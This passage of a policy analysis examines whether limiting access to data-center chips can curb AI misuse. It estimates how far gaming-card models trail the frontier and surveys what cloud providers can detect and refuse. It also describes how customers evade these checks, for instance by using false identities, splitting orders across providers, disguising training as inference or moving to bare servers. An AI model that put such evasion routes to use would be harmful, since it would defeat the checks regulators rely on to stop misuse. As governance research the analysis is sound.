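In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, trail the best models in the world. The card cost less than $2,500, and its 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters with weights rounded to 4 bits. Epoch AI fitted a straight trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models below the size limit (28 billion for the previous generation of card) and another to the scores of the best models of any size, then measured the average distance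 between the lines.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes the two tests above | 6.3 |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

So a gaming card could run a model that matches the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. If they do, the lag in real use is somewhat longer. The result on LM Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, may reflect this. The size limit also assumes 4-bit weights, but the scores come from leaderboards and developers, which usually test a more precise version, so the estimate leaves out any quality lost in rounding.

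Epoch AI lists no newer version of the study among its work on open-weight models through October 2026, but other tests allow a rough update. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5's low reasoning setting and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched its medium setting (*Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence*, 2026). Gemma 4 came out eight months after GPT-5.

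Alibaba made a larger gain with Qwen3.8 27B, which was released in August and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the software developer Willison (2026). That was one point less than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Since GPT-5.4 came out in March, Qwen3.8 27B was roughly five months behind the first closed model at its level. This estimate is approximate because GLM-5.2's own score differed by two points between the two comparisons. The lag on this index doesn't seem to have grown since 2025.

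Open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI says the frontier has gained since September 2024. In October 2025, close to the date of the gaming-card study, Epoch AI put the lag for open models of any size at three months. Restricting a user to one gaming card therefore seems to add a few months to the lag, perhaps as many as nine.

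Both estimates of the lag may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train for, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also depends on the subject. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. Models that run on a gaming card can't be better than the best open model, so their lag in cybersecurity must be at least that long and is probably closer to a year.

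### How a model gets small enough

Rounding each weight to fewer bits is the simplest way to shrink a model. In practice a 4-bit model takes up about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so one with 27 billion parameters needs less than 15 gigabytes. Epoch AI notes that rounding further usually reduces quality considerably. A user can also keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, but then it runs much more slowly.

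Developers can also train a small model on a large one's output (distillation). In January 2025 DeepSeek used text from its large reasoning model R1 to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In data that Epoch AI collected, the original Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond and the distilled one 62%. Four months later, DeepSeek used text from an updated R1 to train a model a quarter of that size, with 8 billion parameters, which scored 61%. A company that publishes a large model therefore makes it easier for others to build good small ones, even if hardly anyone can run the large model at home.

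The third method is to use only some of the weights for each token, as Ergo and Large 4 do. This reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data the chip reads, but not the memory needed. Qwen3 30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, while the similar Qwen3 32B, which uses all of them, scored 66.8%. The lower score is worth accepting on a laptop with plenty of slow memory. On a gaming card, where memory is the tighter limit, a model that uses all its weights is often the better choice. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B, which uses all its weights, matched a model from the same family that uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time.

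Long tasks used to be another obstacle because the model's cache of earlier text also takes up memory. Epoch AI allowed about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, a typical output length for reasoning models in 2025, the cache would need 16 gigabytes, lowering the size limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer designs mostly avoid this problem. In Qwen3.6 27B, three of every four layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Based on the dimensions listed there, the cache for each token takes about one twenty-sixth of the memory that Epoch AI assumed. A gaming graphics card can then hold the 4-bit model and its full window of 262,144 tokens, which is enough for most agents.

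### What small models lose

The clearest loss is factual knowledge. On a test that penalizes wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5 a score of −10 at both settings, Qwen3.5 27B −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30, so size helps. Artificial Analysis doubts that longer reasoning can make up for the missing facts. A user can let the model search the web, but the model still has to identify which pages are accurate.

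The small models did surprisingly well on agent tasks. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' agent index, well above the 46 of GPT-5 at the medium setting, although the two models were equal overall. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Alibaba reports 77.2% for the later Qwen3.6 27B and 73.4% for a related model with 3 billion active parameters. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which requires a model to work through tasks at a command line, it reports 59.3% and 51.5%. The model with 3 billion active parameters does far less arithmetic, but it trails by about twice as many points on Terminal-Bench, which more closely resembles long agent work.

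Qwen also compares Qwen3.8 27B with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released six months earlier. The small model scores lower on a later version of Terminal-Bench (73.0% vs. 78.2%) and on writing whole software projects (42.3% vs. 47.6%), but higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems (61.7% vs. 53.4%).

The last result deserves some suspicion. Four months earlier, Qwen's card for its previous model listed the older Claude Opus 4.5 at 57.1% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than the newer Opus 4.6 scores in the August comparison. Anthropic's model probably didn't get worse, so it's more likely that the score depends heavily on how the test is run. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, also says that two of the other tests in the comparison are Alibaba's own.

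The model does less well in independent tests on harder tasks. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis was using a new version of its index, in which five of the nine tests involve agent work. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 20 on this version. The median for comparable models is 11, so it remains one of the best of its size, but its score can't be compared with the 52 it got in August. The model also depends heavily on long reasoning on the new index, where its score halves to 10 with reasoning switched off. Qwen3.5 27B lost only 5 of its 42 points on the older index when its reasoning was switched off.

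Qwen3.8 27B's reasoning is slow. At 64 tokens per second, the model takes an average of 28.8 minutes per task, almost twice the median for comparable models. A gaming card running one copy at that speed day and night would finish 50 tasks a day. That is plenty for one person with a few targets, but a million tasks would take the card 55 years.

### Many small machines

However, a gaming card has enough memory to run about 15 agents at once, each with 25,000 tokens of context, if the model has 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits and uses the compact cache described above. Each agent could write very roughly 20 tokens per second if the card reaches the same share of its stated bandwidth as data-center chips do.

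By this estimate, the 1,200 agents that shared a message board in OpenAI's test would fit on 80 gaming cards, which together cost about $200,000. They would have to use a weaker model than OpenAI's and would work slowly, especially when reading new text, but they wouldn't strictly need a data center. About six gaming cards can write as much text as one data-center chip running Kimi K2.6 with inputs of this length.

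The largest models are much harder to run this way. Two days before Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen released a version with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. At 4 bits, its weights alone would fill 41 gaming cards. If 41 volunteers each held a slice of the model at home, every token would have to pass through all 41 machines in turn. At 20 milliseconds per step between homes, each token would take 0.8 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take 14 minutes. The network could work on many requests at once, but no single agent would get any faster, and if one volunteer left, all work would be interrupted until a spare took over. Volunteer networks are therefore better at running many separate copies of a small model than one copy of a large one.

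Putting the same 41 cards in one room and connecting them with fast cables avoids most of the delay. The cards would cost about $100,000 and draw some 24 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power of the training clusters that Sastry and colleagues considered conspicuous. Small servers with four or eight data-center chips need even less power. Universities, hospitals and ordinary companies have good reasons to own them, so owning one doesn't by itself give a regulator grounds for suspicion.

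Nobody knows how much computing of this kind is in use. Some owners leave the program that runs their model open to the whole internet, and security researchers can count these machines by scanning for them. But a scan misses machines behind an ordinary home router, may count one machine twice when its address changes, and reveals little about the hardware. The count is therefore a better measure of how many owners are careless than of how much inference happens outside data centers. Exposed machines also matter because other people can use them without paying.

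### How long a limit lasts

Even where a use does need data-center chips today, it may not need them for long. Suppose a control cuts the computing available to a user by a factor R, and the computing needed for the same result falls by a factor g each year. After t years the user needs only 1/g<sup>t</sup> of the original amount. The control stops preventing the result once g<sup>t</sup> = R, so

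delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g

The table gives the delay for different values.

| Cut in computing (R) | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

Because the formula is logarithmic, stricter controls add only a modest amount of time. Cutting compute by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100 is far harder but adds only one year at g = 10. The formula also assumes that g stays constant and that nobody tightens the control in the meantime.

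The right value of g depends on how the control works. If it makes computing more expensive, g should reflect how fast prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At that rate, a hundredfold price rise would delay a user on a fixed budget by two to three years.

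If the control instead caps the amount of chip time, cheaper chips and thinner profit margins don't help the user. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall in prices to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms, and only better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task needs. If the other two together account for a factor of two a year, algorithms account for a factor of 2.5 to 5. A sensible range for the yearly fall in the physical computing a task needs is therefore a factor of 3 to 5, which would offset a hundredfold cut in about three to four years. A cap on the number of chips lies in between, since a user can replace old chips with faster ones and stay within the cap.

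These values are for a user who has a hundredth of the computing. By the estimates above, someone who loses access to 1,000 data-center chips but keeps ten gaming cards has had their computing cut by a factor of nearly 600. At g = 3 to 5, it would take four to six years before the ten cards could do the same work. The hardware premise is therefore true for mass use and may remain so for some time, but a user who needs only one copy of a good model can already run it on a gaming card, with a lag of months.

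### Why estimates of g differ

Values of g above 50 are easy to find when g is measured by the number of weights. Epoch AI's data list GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights (OpenAI never confirmed its size) and give its June 2023 version a rating of 1,275 on LM Arena. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B was rated 1,286, so the number of weights needed for that rating had fallen 67-fold.

A model with fewer weights doesn't always need less computing. According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 27B beats the company's earlier model with 397 billion weights on every major coding benchmark. The new model has almost 15 times fewer weights, but it uses all 27 billion for each token, while the older one used only 17 billion, so the arithmetic per token rose by about 60%. A regulator who caps chip time needs to know about that increase, though someone with a gaming card cares mostly about the total number of weights,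 which determines whether the model fits.

When tokens get cheaper, the price of a task falls by less if the model also writes more. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely between tasks. Over the same period, models began to write much more. According to Epoch AI's study of gaming cards, the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year. If a token costs a tenth as much but the task takes five times as many tokens, the price of the task only halves. Small models often make up for their size by writing more. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens, 2.5 times as many as Gemma 4 31B, which scored three points lower.

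Epoch AI estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The estimate indicates how quickly more companies will be able to produce a model of a given capability, but it reveals little about the cost of running that model. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or spend less on training and have the model reason for longer.

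Finally, comparisons between a new small model and an old large one usually pick the most impressive small model, which its developer may have tuned to the test. In November 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked K2 Horizon 7B slightly above Gemma 4 31B, which Google had released in April. Taken at face value, that is a more than fourfold reduction in parameters in less than eight months, or about ninefold a year. The average small model improved much less, but the best one is the relevant one for misuse, since anyone can download it.

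Much of this progress reaches hardware that people already own. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to about 47 in May 2026. Points on the index don't measure equal amounts of ability, so the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months is too strong. But the laptop didn't change, so export controls or limits on selling new chips would not have slowed the improvement. Models that run on gaming cards also improved between April and August 2026, without needing better hardware. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8 27B scores 42.2% on a long software-engineering test, compared with 13.3% for Qwen3.6 27B, which is the same size.

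### The frontier moves too

Supporters of control over chips can reply that if the models a gaming card can run stay 6 to 12 months behind the most capable models, those models may always need a data center. The recent growth in the size of open models supports this. Qwen's largest model has about 90 times as many parameters as the one for gaming cards, and Kimi K3 is larger still.

It is less clear whether the lag will last. SemiAnalysis claims that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation halves with each generation. Epoch AI, which compares open models with the current frontier, found that their average lag grew from three months to four. Both can be true, because closed models can pull ahead again while open ones are still catching up with an earlier breakthrough. Neither suggests that the lag will soon grow to years.

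Even if models that run on consumer hardware keep lagging behind those in data centers, the lag gives little protection against harms that need only a fixed level of ability. If a model running in a data center can give useful advice about a weapon today, one running on a gaming card could give the same advice within a year or so, though gaps in factual knowledge may delay this.

In cybersecurity, an attacker can profit from a model that lags behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so the attacks only had to be ready before the next update. A gaming card probably can't run a model as good as GLM-5.3 yet, but it will be able to in 2027 if the usual lag holds.

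## What cloud and data center operators can see and refuse

The recognition premise requires that chip owners can recognize a harmful user and refuse service. Their ability to do so depends on what they sell. Some rent out bare servers, while others run a model themselves and sell access to it.

### Bare servers and hosted models

A customer who rents a bare server can install any software and any weights on it. The provider knows who opened the account, how they pay and how many chip-hours they use. It can also measure how much power the chips draw, how much data enters and leaves, and which addresses the data goes to. If the customer encrypts the connection, the provider can't read prompts or answers in the traffic.

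A model host, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, loads the weights itself and charges by the token. Every prompt and answer passes through its software, so it can filter requests even when the model's developer can't. According to Ansari, Google already scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models on Vertex AI for child sexual abuse, in addition to Anthropic's safeguards. A host could add the same kind of check to an open-weight model.

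Users can choose between model hosts and bare rented servers, and those with something to hide have a reason to prefer bare servers. Cost deters only small users, because running a copy of the model on a rented server that is kept fully busy costs hardly more than buying the same output from a model host. Large users, who are the concern of the chokepoint argument, can therefore move to the providers that see least at almost no extra cost.

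How well a provider can recognize an operation running copies of a model depends on the operation's size. One server with eight chips costs about $94,000 a month. A hundred servers can run 32,000 copies for $9.4 million a month. Ten thousand servers can run 3.2 million copies for about $940 million a month, but this would take 80,000 chips, almost 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### Know-your-customer checks

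*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to establish who their customers are, as banks must. The requirement would apply above a threshold of computing power that the government adjusts over time, and providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argue that this is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a government can set how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

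A customer identity check can catch people on a sanctions list and customers the provider has already banned. It also gives the police a name to start from after a crime. It misses a front company with a clean record and a criminal who takes over an honest customer's account. The attackers in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign told Claude they worked for security firms, and they could have told a compute provider the same thing.

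Even a weak identity check works better against large operations than small ones. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of exposing a false identity. Someone who needs one server will probably get it, but someone who rents a hundred under a hundred false names has a 99.4% chance of at least one exposure (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>), if the checks are independent. On average, though, the checks expose only five of the hundred accounts, and the other 95 keep running unless investigators can link them through payments or network addresses. A customer who wants ten thousand servers can hardly hide, and will almost certainly be a large company or a government.

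Egan and Heim wanted a compute threshold high enough to cover only the development of frontier models, but such a threshold would exclude most inference. Lowering it to a single server would also cover hospitals, universities and small businesses.

### Records and reports

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and others, treats compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. In Ansari's summary, the paper gives providers four roles: securing, keeping records, verifying and enforcing. Verification includes checking identities, classifying workloads and accounting for the compute each customer uses.

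Billing records already show how many chip-hours a customer bought, which puts a ceiling on how much inference the customer can have run. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, for instance, an eight-chip server can write at most about 42 billion tokens a month. Operators can't tell from these records what the inference was for.

Operators can also miss how much compute a customer is using if the customer splits the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that all of a cloud provider's customers may be working for one actor, who can divide a job into parallel or successive pieces. To find an actor using a hundred servers spread across a hundred companies, somebody would have to pool the companies' records, including those on customers with a single server. The world's chips at the end of 2025 would have filled about 1.1 million such servers,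 so almost all the customers in the pooled records would be harmless.

Model hosts can keep the prompts too. Ansari reports that OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though it can approve customers for an option that retains nothing. Google keeps prompts for 90 days when its software flags them as suspicious, and for 60 days with certain powerful models. Logs kept for a month would still be available for investigating an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents within ten days, but they would be gone if the victim discovered an intrusion half a year later.

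### Telling inference from training

Researchers have worked extensively on identifying what a chip is doing without reading its data. Network traffic is one clue. Servers that train a model together have to combine their results repeatedly, which moves large amounts of data between them. Servers that each run their own copy of a model don't need to exchange anything, and the text they produce contains little data. A full server writing 16,000 tokens per second sends out roughly 64 kilobytes per second, less than a video call. A hundred busy servers that hardly communicate are therefore more likely to be doing inference than training one model. Network traffic doesn't help with a single server, because the data exchanged during training stays inside the machine.

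Other methods use the chip's own readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that first determines whether a job is AI, then whether it is training or inference. The second step uses only ratios and patterns over time, not absolute levels of power and memory, so a customer can't fool it by imitating the power level of a different chip.

But a dishonest operator can fake or replay such readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) avoids this by using an external probe to measure the current flowing to an Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. From five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other kinds of program, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The researchers also tried four ways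 of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a detector hardened only against other disguises caught at least 99% of the training.

Operators are easier to mislead when their measurements are coarser. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that inference can look like training if the requests arrive in regular bursts, and that a decoy can reproduce the rhythm of training without producing a model.

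Providers may do better to ask customers what they intend to run and watch for anything else. The signature check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is trained only on the declared work and flags whatever differs from it. If the method works outside the laboratory, it would flag a customer who claims to be serving a chatbot but starts training a model.

All of this research is about detecting hidden training, and it does little to support the recognition premise. Learning that a customer is running inference rules out hardly anyone, since most AI chips are used for inference. A million scam conversations use the same amount of power as a million help desk calls, and the problem is the same whether the customer uses one server or ten thousand.

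A company hosting a mixture-of-experts model could learn roughly what its customers use it for without reading any text. A log of which experts each request activates can indicate whether customers are mostly writing code or looking up facts. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as two to three years away because no provider in his survey offers it. It would not distinguish a hacker from an ordinary programmer, since both write code.

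### Usage limits and shutdown

A provider can limit how much each account uses without identifying the customer. By Ansari's account, the highest of Anthropic's standard tiers allows, per minute, 4,000 requests, up to 10 million tokens of input and up to 800,000 tokens of output. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second and reads 25 tokens for each one it writes uses 75,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output per minute. The output limit would allow a customer about 270 such agents, and the input limit about 130 if none of the input is cached. At these rates, a single account on that tier could not have run the 1,200 agents that shared a message board at OpenAI.

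A customer could get around a per-account limit by opening several accounts. Payment history is a weak barrier, since OpenAI's published requirement for its highest usage tier is $1,000 in past payments. Limits therefore depend on identity checks to prevent one person from holding many accounts. For bare servers, the equivalent is a quota of chips per customer, which has no effect on someone who needs only one server.

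Shutdown is the simplest measure and the only one that stops a harmful operation outright. Anthropic's policy, for example, escalates from slowing a customer's use to suspending and then closing the account. But a cloud customer who is shut down keeps the weights and any finished work, and can start again elsewhere within hours. If a provider takes a week to notice, one server can generate 9.7 billion tokens in that time, enough for four million conversations of the length Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

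The table compares the measures for bare servers.

| Measure | One server | A hundred servers | Ten thousand servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer check | A false identity usually passes | Some of many false identities fail | The customer is too big to be unknown |
| Records and reports | Useful to the police afterwards | Show the total only if one company rents out all the servers or companies pool records | Show the total but not the purpose |
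| Telling inference from training | Possible with a probe, but doesn't reveal the purpose | Easier with network traffic, same gap | Same gap |
| Usage limits | No effect | Work unless the customer splits the order | Work if the provider wants them to |
| Shutdown | The customer can restart elsewhere within hours | A serious delay if providers warn each other | Few places could replace the chips |

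### How mature the tools are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, is the broadest survey of these tools. Of its twenty mechanisms, six monitor inference, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated fifteen as "currently deployable", two as needing a few years of integration, two as needing research and one as speculative. The speculative one is measuring the energy used by individual requests for regulatory purposes.

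"Currently deployable" means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology in production, for whatever reason. Counting tokens qualifies because companies bill by the token. Ansari based the ratings on documentation that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had online in May 2026. He searched it by keyword instead of reading it all (Amazon's guide alone has about 4,800 pages), and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

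A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, picked at random. The two raters agreed on five, and the second rater was stricter by one step on the other two. This gives a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74 and an unweighted value of 0.53. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Because the sample is small, the weighted value is sensitive to a single rating. Ansari calculates that changing one would move it by about 0.13.

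The second rater checked only readiness, so Ansari alone judged how well each mechanism holds up against different adversaries, and that judgment matters more for the recognition premise. He considered four roles (the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it) at three levels of resources. He rated thirteen mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user. Against a state that runs the model itself, he rated seventeen inadequate and three only partially protective.

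One of those three is rate limiting, on the grounds that even a state must use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems to overstate what rate limiting can do, because a state with its own data centers can set its own limits.

The more important caveat is that the surveyed services are model hosts. On a bare server the customer controls the software, so the provider no longer controls prompt logs, output filters or restrictions on an agent's tools. It can still check identity, set quotas, control location and shut the server down, but little else. The count of fifteen therefore describes providers that a careful criminal would avoid, and Ansari does not rate models on people's own machines.

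### What the law required at the end of 2026

None of the AI rules that Ansari reviewed imposes a duty tied to inference. The training threshold in the European Union's AI Act, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, creates obligations only for the model's developer. Britain's code of practice for frontier AI is not statutory. Ansari expects EU rules on reporting data centers' energy use to push providers toward measuring how much energy inference uses, but those measurements would reveal little about what the inference was for. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

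The United States came closest to a general know-your-customer duty. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs. EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that the programs would identify foreign customers, whatever they used the servers for. The proposal would therefore have covered a foreigner who rented one server for inference, but not an American who did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' AI work, but only if it could result in training a large model useful for cyberattacks.

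Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, pointed out that the department's broad proposal extended to content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, and called it potentially burdensome. A fixed burden is hardest on small firms, which make up most of the members of i2Coalition, the industry group that wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

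The proposed rule seems never to have become law. The comment period closed in April 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reports, but the customer checks rest on an older order, which he issued in January 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In 2026 a vendor's guide, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, still described the final rule as yet to come.

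BIS has since introduced customer checks through export law instead. An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide a lot of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the new rule appears to expand the agency's authority, and notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on the subject.

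The rule covers inference because it counts the computing power a customer can use. Earlier BIS guidance, from May 2025, had singled out model training for Chinese companies as a warning sign, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Suppliers now have to ask whom a data center serves, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data center won't answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule also covers access through intermediaries, so operators may need to identify their customers' customers.

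The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. It also equals about 300 GB200s, based on Epoch AI's figure for the GB200's speed, and those could run 12,000 copies of Large 4 with short inputs. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack together probably needed fewer chips than that.

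The rule adds up computing power only within one data center or across linked ones, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as sites that share computing resources or workloads. Training a large model needs such links but running separate copies doesn't, so a restricted company could perhaps run copies at several unconnected sites and stay under the threshold at each. The rule restricts customers only by where they come from and how much they rent, so a fraudster from an unlisted country can rent as much as before.

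### Privacy and look-alike workloads

Most of these measures use information that providers already collect for billing, but reading prompts does not. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow as much of it as enforcement needs. A hospital may rent a bare server so that nobody else reads its patients' records. If providers had to inspect what their customers process, both hospitals and criminals might buy their own servers, and providers would then see less than they do now.

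Supporters of checks can reply that a provider may not need to read customers' data. Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and issues a signed statement of which software is running. Nvidia offers this for its H100 and B200 chips. In principle, a provider could require customers to run a misuse filter inside this environment that sends the provider only an alert when it detects misuse. But none of the services in Ansari's survey offers such protection through its model interface, and no law yet requires it in a form that protects privacy. Without the filter, the same technology lets the provider see even less of what its customers are doing.

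Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use. They could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the prompt or the weights, but for leading models they require orders of magnitude too much computation. They also would not help much here, because the model's identity is rarely in doubt and the provider needs to know what the customer is doing with it.

Even full access to prompts may not show whether an agent is breaking into a network or testing it with permission. Anthropic had such access during the GTG-1002 campaign and OpenAI had it during the attack on Hugging Face, yet neither prevented the break-ins. Agents that test a company's defenses at its request scan networks, try passwords and write attack code, just as criminals' agents do. The difference is whether the target agreed, which usually can't be established from the conversation.

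Because harmful users are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can flag far more harmless customers than harmful ones. If a model host had a million customers, 100 of them harmful, a filter that caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful customers and about 10,000 harmless ones. Automatically refusing everyone flagged would deny service to more than 100 harmless customers for each harmful one, and investigating every case would be slow and intrusive.

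Checking the largest customers is more manageable because there are fewer of them. The world's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied at most about 11,000 customers with a hundred servers each, or about a hundred customers with ten thousand each. A provider could ask every customer of that size what the servers are for and require evidence, such as contracts with the companies whose networks the customer's agents test, without inspecting smaller customers' prompts. This would make the recognition premise plausible for large operations that stay with one provider. An operator who spread a hundred servers across a hundred providers would face only the light checks meant for small customers, unless the providers compared names and payment details.

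## Who owns the chips, and which states would have to cooperate

A customer refused by one compute provider can try another, so refusal works only if so few companies and governments control the chips that the customer runs out of alternatives.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, counting each chip by its speed relative to an Nvidia H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running.

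The table combines several of Epoch AI's estimates. The shares in the third and last rows are what remains after subtracting the others.

| Owner | Approximate share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | 25% |
| Meta | 10% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | 36% |
| Buyers in China, not counting smuggled chips | 6% |
| xAI | 3% |
| Everyone else | 20% |

The last row includes national laboratories, companies that buy chips for their own use, and "neoclouds", which are smaller and newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The largest neocloud is CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of data center capacity, enough for roughly 3 to 5% of the world's total. Epoch AI also names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda and says there are "at least dozens more", but has no figure for their combined share. This row is the least certain part of the table. In April 2026 Epoch AI found a counting error that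 had inflated it by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total.

The leading AI developers use less than half of all AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. The total is still below half if it includes the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, which may have used about half of their parent companies' chips. The rest of the capacity probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators and the systems that select social media posts and advertisements.

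If the leading developers agreed to refuse someone service, more than half of the world's chips would be outside the agreement. The power to refuse lies mainly with the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that they own virtually all the computing OpenAI and Anthropic use, and that a developer may have no operational control over the chips on which a cloud company offers its models.

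The developers' share may grow quickly. In an illustration that Epoch AI itself calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start out using a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple their use every year while the total triples, so they use about 80% within five years. That would leave less for others to rent, but it wouldn't change the number of companies that own chips.

### Why inference spreads out

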